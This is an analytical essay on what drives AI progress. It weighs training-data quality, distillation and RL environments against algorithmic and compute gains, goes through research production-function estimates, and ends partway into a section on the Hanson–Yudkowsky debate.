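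Web crawls are full of spam, duplicates and badly extracted pages. A model trained on them uses much of its compute learning to predict text that nobody needs. Filtering frees that compute for more useful text.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a controlled test of the effect of training data. They gathered 240 trillion tokens of web text and fixed the training recipe at each of five scales, so that only the training set varied. Their own pipeline extracts the text from each page, removes spam with simple rules, deletes near-duplicates, and keeps the 10 per cent of remaining documents that a small classifier scores highest. The classifier was trained on about 400,000 documents, half examples of good text and half random web pages.

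The table shows results for models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. Each score is an average over 22 tests, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect answers.

| Training set | Score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| Classifier with Wikipedia as the good examples | 35.7 |
| Classifier with answers to instructions and Reddit explanations as the good examples | 41.0 |

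The first four are older public collections. Choosing good examples mattered more than choosing between those collections, and the best examples were not the obvious ones. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgements of quality were of limited use in picking good training text.

According to Gundlach and colleagues, the study claims a 10-fold efficiency gain for its best dataset, with most older web datasets within a factor of 3 of one another. The study's own headline comparisons show slightly smaller gains. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 64 per cent on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 per cent with 6.6 times the compute. Text quality explains at most part of that difference in compute, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 that make the best use of training compute.

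A comparison within the study avoids this problem. Li and colleagues trained models of the same size on their own dataset and on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The model trained on 140 billion tokens of their dataset did better than the one trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. So even between two carefully filtered datasets from the same period, the number of tokens a model needs to reach the same performance can differ by a factor of more than 2.

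The gains from strict filtering probably shrink in larger models, which seem to benefit from more variety than small models can handle. *DataComp-LM* found that datasets ranked similarly across the scales it tested, but the largest was 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best filter kept only 3 per cent of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP and would keep about 30 per cent at 10²³ FLOP. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the study's largest models took 10²² FLOP.

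### Changing the mix

Developers also decide how much text to take from each source. Li and colleagues tested a common mix in which a third of the text comes from Wikipedia, books, code, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. Adding these sources to C4 raised a small model's score from 23.7 to 25.9. But the score fell from 31.1 to 29.9 when they were added to the best filtered dataset, because they replaced text that was already more useful for the tests.

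The right data mix also depends on what the model is for. Filtered web text left the model weak at programming and mathematics, so Li and colleagues added datasets of code and mathematics for their largest training run. Adding such data helps some tasks and can hurt others, so no single efficiency gain describes its effect.

### Synthetic text and distillation

Synthetic text is text that a model writes for training. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why it works well in mathematics and programming. A model produces many problems with solutions, a program checks them, and only the correct ones go into the training set. Checking an answer is easier than finding it, so this text can be better than the model's usual output. Models can also rephrase scarce, valuable documents, so that the next model trains on the same facts in new words rather than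 on repeated copies.

With distillation, the training text comes from a stronger model. An early case is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and took 3 per cent of BERT's training compute. That is a more than 30-fold reduction in compute for a developer who already has BERT. A developer who starts with neither model must train both, which takes 103 per cent of BERT's compute, so distillation saves them no training compute.

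For this reason, distillation mainly helps followers. Transformer reports that small companies can multiply their effective compute several-fold by training on the outputs of the best models, and that Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing so illicitly. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that data must be the main driver of progress, because open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy a model's outputs through its public interface, but not the settings and tricks its developer used in training, so catching up would be harder if those mattered most. The argument is plausible, but methods also spread through published papers and staff who change jobs.

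### Task environments for reinforcement learning

A task environment combines a simulated workspace with a way to check the result. It might contain a software project with a missing feature, or a copy of an online shop. The model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. Patel describes this as another way to make synthetic data, because developers use compute to find good attempts and then train the model to reproduce them.

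This only works if the model sometimes succeeds, so laboratories also pay experts for worked examples, often in very narrow skills. Patel cites job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings.

Good environments are hard to build outside programming. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel uses this to explain why models have been slow to learn to operate ordinary computer programs, even though success is easy to check. A thousand agents can work on copies of a software project, but a real online shop would soon block a thousand agents practising at its checkout, so developers have to build a replica of each site or application, which takes a lot of labour.

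Reinforcement learning environments are hard to classify as either data or algorithms. Millidge counts reinforcement learning on checkable tasks among the few important algorithmic advances of recent years, but adds that it became possible only when models were good enough to solve some problems unaided. The training method needs these tasks, which were of little use before developers had the method. As with compute and software, how much credit each factor gets for a joint gain depends on which is counted first.

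### What laboratories spend on data

Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025, and Millidge believes most of it came from large AI laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that the data-related costs of OpenAI and Anthropic, including environments, are in the billions of dollars. In June 2026, Patel said the industry had revenue of billions of dollars a year and predicted that it would soon reach tens of billions.

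Laboratories spend these sums because they expect expert data to pay off. They still spend more on compute, which cost OpenAI about $9 billion in 2025 for research and development alone. Spending is a poor measure of data's contribution to progress. A better web filter requires some researchers' time and a modest amount of compute, but no expert writing. When a laboratory uses compute to generate synthetic text or run environments, it records the expense as compute, even though the product is data.

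### Rebuilding GPT-2 on newer text

People have rebuilt GPT-2 several times, which offers a chance to measure the effect of newer text. In May 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, trained the smallest version on 10 billion tokens from FineWeb, a large filtered web collection. This took 90 minutes and cost $20 (Willison, 2024). He then rebuilt the full model for $672. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* attributes the saving mainly to better chips. By January 2026, his nanochat project could beat GPT-2's benchmark score for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. Karpathy calculated that the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year (quoted in Willison, 2026).

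Karpathy believes OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens. He trained on a newer dataset, FineWeb-Edu, and compared results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage. He matched the full GPT-2 model with fewer than 30 billion tokens and the smallest with fewer than 10 billion. This suggests that the newer text is 3 to 4 times as efficient for the full model and about 10 times as efficient for the smallest.

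Much of that gain comes from using text better. GPT-2's dataset held only about 9 billion tokens, so training on 100 billion meant repeating it about eleven times, and a model learns less from each repetition. For the smallest GPT-2, 100 billion tokens is also about 800 per parameter, 40 times the Chinchilla ratio. OpenAI would have captured part of the gain by collecting more text of the same quality, training on it once and stopping sooner.

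A later change to nanochat gives a cleaner comparison. In March 2026, contributors replaced its training text with ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, and the time needed to beat GPT-2 fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. Training was about 1.4 times faster, even though the earlier text was already well filtered. The true speedup may be slightly smaller, because the earlier run exceeded the target score by a wider margin.

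### Old and new recipes on old and new text

As a direct test, Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a small version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe and one public text collection. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections range from OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's dataset, to UltraFineWeb.

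They trained combinations of these with budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and searched for the best split between parameters and tokens in each case. They compared the results by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because some collections are easier to predict than others, which would make loss an unfair measure.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total efficiency gain | Gain per year |
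|---|---|---|
| New recipe, old text | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Old recipe, new text | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| New recipe and new text | about 15× | 1.57× |

Patel and Han emphasise that the gain from data was 3.24 times the gain from recipes. They also conclude that the two are mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. The total in the last row of the table, which compounds their yearly rate over six years, complicates that conclusion. If the gains were independent in terms of compute, they would multiply to about 44, but the total is only 15. Effects on scores can add up even when compute savings overlap, because equal steps in score do not always require equal multiples of compute.

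Because the gains from data and the recipe overlap, data's share depends on which is counted first. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 92 per cent of the joint gain if counted first and 52 per cent if counted after the recipe. Data therefore contributed at least half of the gain in this experiment, though its lead is less secure than the comparison of 12.0 with 3.7 suggests.

Repetition can't explain much of this result. At 10¹⁹ FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, a model needs roughly 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has about 9 billion. The models could train on OpenWebText without repeating any data, so most of the gain must come from the content of the newer text. This makes the experiment better evidence for the data account than the GPT-2 replications are.

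The experiment is still very small. Chinchilla used about 59,000 times as much compute as its largest runs. Patel and Han point out that many improvements to models since 2019 were valuable because they made large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable or saving memory. Such improvements barely show up in small models. They also expect filtering to matter less at large scale. But larger runs would also run out of old text. With 100 times the compute, a balanced model would have to read OpenWebText more than six times. Data's share could therefore rise or fall with scale, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

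The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a collection with many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer programs, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because the tests favor familiarity with ordinary English web pages. A programming test might have reversed the order. The experiment used no purchased expert data and did not study synthetic text, so it provides no evidence about whether the billions laboratories spend on data are well spent.

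Most of the collections are different selections from the same web crawl. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, noted that researchers could find many such improvements just by training on different selections and comparing the results. This counts as data progress, but it comes from research and could speed up if AI systems learned to run the experiments.

### Byrnes's five kinds of algorithmic progress

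In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes categorizes the advances behind the usual estimates. He stresses that he wrote it quickly and has no experience training language models.

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architecture, optimiser, tokeniser | Probably under 10× since 2018, apart from the transformer and its proper tuning |
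| Longer context | Forms of attention that need less memory | Very important, but hard to quantify |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 3× to 20× on a fixed setup, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert examples, synthetic text, distillation | Important, but unknown |
| New kinds of training and use | Human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | Not really a gain in efficiency |

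His figure for the core algorithm works out to about 30 per cent a year, close to the 24 per cent that Patel and Han measured for recipes. Both are well below the usual estimates of several-fold a year.

Byrnes accepts that the cost of running a model of fixed quality falls about threefold a year, but he attributes this mainly to distillation. Better large models make better teachers, so a small model today can match a bigger one from last year. One reader objected that distillation should give only a single jump. Byrnes answered that the gains continue as long as the teachers improve. If he is right, the cost is falling because of whatever made the teachers better, which may be compute or algorithms as much as data.

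Byrnes disagrees mainly with two estimates of training efficiency. Following Gundlach and colleagues, he thinks the estimate by Ho and colleagues mostly reflects the transformer's growing advantage at scale. He also disputes a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that better methods now cut the compute needed by about 4-fold a year. He takes Amodei to imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, and suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60 to 40 per cent, and its engineers then restore it to 60. If the company counts this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the new chips at full value, it has counted the same improvement twice. Some readers replied that Amodei was describing only the current rate, in which case the total would be much smaller.

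To check his account, Byrnes split nanochat's 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimisation and 8-fold from data. Excluding hardware, data accounts for about 45 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes guessed the figure for data so that the factors would multiply to 600, so the split shows only that his account is consistent with the saving.

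The line between data and algorithms is open to dispute. The reader who questioned Byrnes's account of distillation also argued that synthetic data belongs with algorithms, because better algorithms produce it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, generated all its own training data, and few people would credit its success to data collection. FineWeb-Edu is also hard to classify, because software selected its pages. Anyone who counts inventing a filter as algorithmic progress, and only buying new text as data progress, will find much less data progress than Millidge does.

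### Data's share depends on the test

Byrnes also points out a limit to Millidge's argument. Better training data helps only a little with predicting a fixed collection of text, which is the measure Ho and colleagues used, but it can help a great deal with benchmark questions. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues is consistent with this. It left a factor of 6.5 unexplained between 2012 and 2023, and even if better data accounted for all of it, that would be only about 1.2-fold a year, compared with 1.5-fold on Patel and Han's benchmarks.

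OpenAI's later *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows how far the two measures can diverge. It reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a private test set. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. A change of tokeniser may distort the comparison, and the test set is small. We would expect this pattern if developers were mainly buying and generating data for particular tasks, but better reinforcement learning methods would also produce it.

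The most serious objection to measuring data progress with benchmarks is that developers can choose text because it resembles the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a method that does this deliberately, by ranking web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks and training on the highest-ranked ones. Across more than 500 models, this gave a 2.1-fold efficiency gain over the best dataset from *DataComp-LM* and a 4.7-fold gain over unfiltered text. The researchers removed passages that overlapped with the test questions, so the models did not simply memorise answers.

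The gain came at the expense of broader abilities. When the researchers targeted 39 other benchmarks instead, their models still matched or beat those trained on older datasets on the original ten, so a wide enough set of targets can produce generally useful text. But ordinary filters are also fitted to benchmarks. Li and colleagues chose their unusual set of good examples by comparing benchmark scores across alternatives. Removing suspected test questions from their data did not lower the results, which rules out simple leakage but not this kind of fitting.

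Millidge largely accepts the point. He compares the models' gains to the Flynn effect (the long rise in average human IQ scores) and to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. Llama 2 may well know more about obscure internet forums than Qwen3, but hardly anybody wants that knowledge. A gain on tasks that people care about is real progress even if it is narrow. But analysts go wrong when they treat it as a gain in general ability and expect it to carry over to tasks that nobody prepared the model for.

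### Fast progress without distilled models

Anson Ho raises a different doubt, noting that some studies try to exclude distilled models and those trained on synthetic data, yet still find very fast progress. For example, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated progress of 6-fold a year without distilled models and about 5-fold with them. If copying from stronger models were the main cause of the progress, excluding distilled models should have lowered the estimate.

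This counts against distillation as the main explanation, but much less against better data in general, because a model with no teacher can still benefit from better filters, a better data mix and expert examples. The exclusions are also imperfect, because companies rarely disclose where their training data came from. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5. He believes that data quality and scale-dependent algorithms both matter, but he is not convinced that either explanation works quantitatively.

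### What a larger experiment would need

A convincing test would repeat Patel and Han's design with far more compute. The largest standard setting in *DataComp-LM* takes 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, about 1,100 times their biggest budget, and 7,300 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Training all four combinations of an old or new recipe with an old or new dataset would cost about $88,000 at the roughly $3 an hour that Karpathy's runs cost. Careful tuning and repeated runs would make the total several times higher, but a university group or a small company could still afford it. Repeating the four runs at two or three smaller scales would show whether the gains from data and from methods grow or shrink with scale.

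Much of the experiment's money should go to tuning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) warns that differences between architectures can almost disappear in small experiments once researchers tune every model carefully, and that published baselines are often badly tuned. Its standard Llama model scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's version with the same data and budget. If researchers tuned the old recipe less carefully than the new one, they would credit new methods with gains that come from better settings. The paper also argues that strong training data makes differences between architectures easier to see, because models learn more skills from it. A method that looks worthless on text from 2019 could therefore look valuable on text from 2025.

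To separate the effect of better text from that of more text, researchers could also train a model on a version of the new dataset cut down to the size of the old one. They would also need to report loss on several fixed texts alongside benchmark scores, and include tests written after the datasets were finished, so that nobody could have chosen the training text to suit the tests. For distilled or synthetic text, the total compute should include that of the model that generated it.

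Post-training is much harder to test this way. A model from 2019 would almost never complete a task in a modern environment, so it would have no successes to learn from. Combining the old method with the new data would produce no gain, however good the environments were.

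## Do new algorithms come from ideas or from experiments?

Better methods explain part of AI progress, and finding them takes both ideas and compute to test them. If good ideas are the scarce input, algorithmic insight is a source of progress in its own right. But if compute for experiments is scarce, much of what looks like insight also depends on compute.

Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher for nine years, thinks hardware sets the pace of AI progress. He argues that good software ideas are mostly available already and have to wait until computers are cheap enough to support them. He also recalls never seeing one choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. The transformer, which appeared after he wrote this in 2014, seems at most a partial counterexample, because its advantage grows with compute and it would have been worth far less on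 the computers of a decade earlier.

The opposing view is that researchers' thought is the scarce input. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) describe how researchers could substitute thought for compute by choosing their experiments more carefully, or by designing small ones that answer the same question as a large one. (An intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration in which AI systems improve AI.) Sceptics reply that someone eventually has to test an idea in a run that takes a lot of compute.

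### A formula for research

Economists describe this trade-off with a research production function, a formula for how much research a laboratory gets from its inputs. Whitfill and Wu's version has two inputs, compute for experiments (K) and researchers' labour (L):

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research output and γ is the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

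Suppose labour (L) and compute have equal weights and both start at 1, and then labour grows while compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is F = 2/(1 + 1/L), which stays below 2 however large L becomes. At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of L, so 1,000 times the labour gives about 32 times the output.

| Elasticity | 2× labour | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
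|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.83 | 1.40× | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 3.2× | 32× | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46× | 4.3× | 266× | No limit |

An elasticity below 1 always implies a ceiling, but the ceiling can be high. Using the value in the second row, Davidson finds in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that unlimited labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold.

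Research output is not quite the same as progress. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at this rate:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the current quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so twice the research output gives less than twice the progress.

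*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues informally that labour matters a great deal. It imagines an AI company with slower researchers and 800 employees instead of 4,000, which would presumably make much slower progress. It then asks why today's staffing should be so special that cutting it does great harm while adding to it does little good.

The production function suggests a possible answer. At an elasticity of 0.5, a company that starts with balanced inputs loses two thirds of its output if it cuts labour to a fifth, but if it increases labour 50 times, its output slightly less than doubles. Companies choose their staff and compute to suit each other, so we expect them to be near that balance. The thought experiment is good evidence that labour matters now, but it doesn't show how much adding labour would help.

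### What laboratories spent

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Wages came from financial statements where these existed and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute they used the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. They then fitted this equation, where H is the number of employees:

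ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But this equation treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. As frontier models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything about them. Whitfill and Wu fitted a second model, in which the input is the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run. The elasticity was then −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

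The two models reach different conclusions because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as it became much cheaper relative to wages, so they were probably using it to replace something else. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, because frontier models grew faster than the price of compute fell. By that measure, companies spent a growing share as the price rose, so they probably couldn't do without the experiments.

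Whitfill and Wu also varied the sample and the method.

| Version | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

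They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1 and the rest of its column is above 1. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would still allow unlimited labour to raise research output more than 300-fold.

The data on research compute are a much bigger problem. Companies don't publish this figure, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, which leaves little basis for estimating how companies trade experiments off against staff. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is also very different from a third: about nine times as much compute went to experiments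 and other development work as to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias the result if the true ratio was constant, but could distort both estimates if it changed over the decade.

History gives some reason to doubt that labour and raw compute are strong complements. Compute per researcher has grown by orders of magnitude, and most of that increase would have been wasted if each researcher could use only a fixed amount. This objection is much weaker against the second model, because the compute used per experiment has grown too.

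The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments must grow with frontier training runs to remain useful. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made experiments more efficient, so the same chips can do more research. That helps if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size. If they need experiments near the frontier, better algorithms improve the experiments and the frontier runs in the same proportion, and a laboratory can run only as many of these experiments as before.

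### How much compute past inventions used

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines the size of the experiments behind 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had adopted. Where the original paper on an innovation gave enough detail, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments it reported.

Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including the ablations, on a single machine with eight chips. One Nvidia H100 chip could do that many operations in about 11 hours at peak speed. Training Chinchilla took about 15,000 times as much compute. FlashAttention took about 15 times as much compute as the transformer. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method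 for spreading training across many chips, used a negligible number of operations but needed a system with nearly 600 times the computing speed of the transformer's machine.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. Researchers could still have run the published experiments for about half of the innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The share is similar under a limit of eight H100 chips. He concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which counts against a strong version of the hardware account.

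His figures leave out much of the experimentation behind a discovery, though. A paper seldom reports all the failed experiments that preceded the successful ones, and other groups often do the work of showing that a method still helps in large models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. The transformer fits only half of this claim, because its inventors found it with little compute, but their experiments could not show how well it would work with thousands of times more.

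The compute used for published innovations has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed a significant amount. Cheaper chips account for just over a quarter of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and the rest came from using more hardware or running it for longer. If the trend continued, the median for such innovations would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, more than was used to train Chinchilla. But the trend shows how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Researchers with large clusters tend to run large experiments, and Barnett expects that those with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

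### What companies' budgets imply

Research budgets also suggest how much compute matters relative to staff. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage gain in research from 1 per cent more of that input. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute's share at about two thirds. Companies therefore behave as if 1 per cent more compute added about twice as much research as 1 per cent more research staff.

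This makes it possible to divide the growth in research effort between the two inputs. Ho and Whitfill estimate that, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With weights of two thirds for compute and one third for labour, compute accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth in research effort on a logarithmic scale. The calculation supports the view that experiments drive progress, but it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. Budget shares measure the value of a little more compute or labour at today's mix, so they can't be used to predict what would happen if one input grew a thousandfold and the other stayed fixed.

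Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI, reported in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), are that each doubling of research effort brings 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of software efficiency. If compute has a weight of two thirds in research effort and stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers brings only a third as much, or about 0.4 to 0.6 doublings.

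Those estimates measure research effort by the number of published papers, which misses ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer's residual connections, which let information skip past a layer of the network, draw heavily on computer vision research. Leaving out such contributions can make a field's own researchers look more productive than they are. It can also make the measured returns to research too low if outside research grew more slowly than the effort counted.

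Cunningham and colleagues have compiled the available figures and the gaps that prevent a firmer answer.

| Quantity | Available figures | Missing figures |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress | Estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year | Training compute of models since 2024 |
| Research labour | Total staff at frontier laboratories grew 2-fold to 3-fold a year in 2023–2025 | Researchers and engineers counted separately from other staff |
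| Compute for experiments | About 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 | Spending over time and by type of experiment |
| Compute for AI systems that help with research | OpenAI reported that the share used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months | The level of spending |
| Substitution between labour and experiments | Whitfill and Wu's estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues call inconclusive | Trials that vary labour and compute deliberately |

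One inexpensive proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But in the equal-weights example, doubling the researchers gives 1.33 times the output at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.46 times at an elasticity of 2, and few managers could guess precisely enough to detect such a small difference. Asking about ten times the researchers would work better, since the answers would then be 1.8 and 4.3, although managers have less experience of such a large change.

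### More researchers or better ones

All these estimates count researchers as if they were interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a few people's judgement matters far more than the number of staff, headcount is a poor measure of the supply of ideas.

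An experiment with AI agents gives some evidence that judgement can be scarce even when attempts are cheap. By April 2026, according to METR, AI agents had been credited with four records in the NanoGPT speedrun. But when METR compared agents with human contributors, Cunningham and colleagues report, the agents found improvements cheaply at first and then made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' budget covered compute for experiments as well as the cost of running the agents, so a shortage of compute does not readily explain the plateau. The agents seem to have run out of improvements they knew how to find. But their results came from a single run, and later systems may do better.

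Even excellent researchers may not speed up progress much if they can't divide the work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) contrasts research with ordinary production. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least make twice as much of the same product, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced hardly more than one would have. More researchers help only if they can work on different parts of a problem and then combine their results.

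Trammell identifies two obstacles to speeding up research by doing more of it in parallel. The first is that some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and each training run is itself a long sequence of steps. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but shortening each sequence requires faster chips or other new technology. The second is that researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and agree on what to try next. Adding copies of the same mind may not make this much easier. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

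Trammell therefore treats the ability to divide and recombine research as a separate input, which better tools can improve. The usual models still hold if this ability grows as fast as the supply of research effort. If it grows more slowly, progress is slower than those models predict, and extra researchers may raise the rate of progress without making it keep accelerating. He thinks that in the past, a lack of researchers and equipment usually limited progress more than this ability did. His argument therefore matters more for a future with millions of automated researchers than for explaining progress so far.

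### Testing the inputs directly

Ho and Whitfill argue that analysts have learned most of what they can from existing data and should now run experiments. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful innovations they find. Random assignment would avoid the bias that arises when the best researchers also get the most compute. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, small experiments can replace large ones, and compute is less of a bottleneck than Whitfill and Wu's second model implies.

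To study the limits on dividing up research, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. The time needs to be fixed because progress can slow either when agents get in one another's way or when they have used up the easy improvements, and the two look alike from outside. Researchers could look for the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, then test whether better coordination tools change it.

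Small trials can't fully answer the question for frontier models. As Ho and Whitfill acknowledge, testing whether an innovation works at the frontier takes the compute of a frontier training run, which only a handful of organisations have.

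## Is intelligence a few general principles or a mass of detail?

Hanson thinks a capable mind is mostly an accumulation of particular skills and facts, so no single discovery can supply much of it. This is why he believes hardware matters more than ideas. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives far more weight to a few deep insights than Hanson does, and they have argued about this since the 1990s.

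### Would the important insights fit on one page?

In 1998, on a mailing list for futurists, Hanson argued that if half a dozen big insights had produced most of the progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. But AI programmers need years of reading and experience, so he concluded that lots of little insights must matter.

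In a reply under the subject line "Singularity: Human AI to superhuman", Yudkowsky (1998) pointed out that the central idea of general relativity takes two sentences to write down and years to understand. He also summarised the ideas behind several AI programs in a sentence or two each. He described the idea behind neural networks as letting many small trainable elements learn a pattern, instead of programming it explicitly.

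That sentence describes the basis of every modern language model, but nobody who read it in 1998 could have built one. An insight can be short and very valuable and still require much other knowledge to use, so we can't use the one-page test to decide which of them was right.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the researcher Douglas Lenat. Lenat's program EURISKO used rules of thumb to improve its own rules of thumb, and both men found it impressive. Lenat concluded that AI researchers had already found most of the big improvements, and that progress now depended on collecting a huge number of small pieces of knowledge. He went on to build Cyc, a database of commonsense facts that people entered by hand. Hanson thought Lenat had drawn the right lesson. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many small ones.

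Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky claimed that all insights are the same size. In the later debate, Hanson said that they probably follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones. Yudkowsky could accept that too, because a power law can describe very different histories. They disagree about how steep the curve is. Suppose a field has 1,000 insights and the value of the k-th largest is proportional to 1/k^s, so that a larger s means a steeper curve. The ten largest contribute 8 per cent of the total value if s is 0.5, 39 per cent if s is 1 and 94 per cent if s is 2.

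### The debate of 2008

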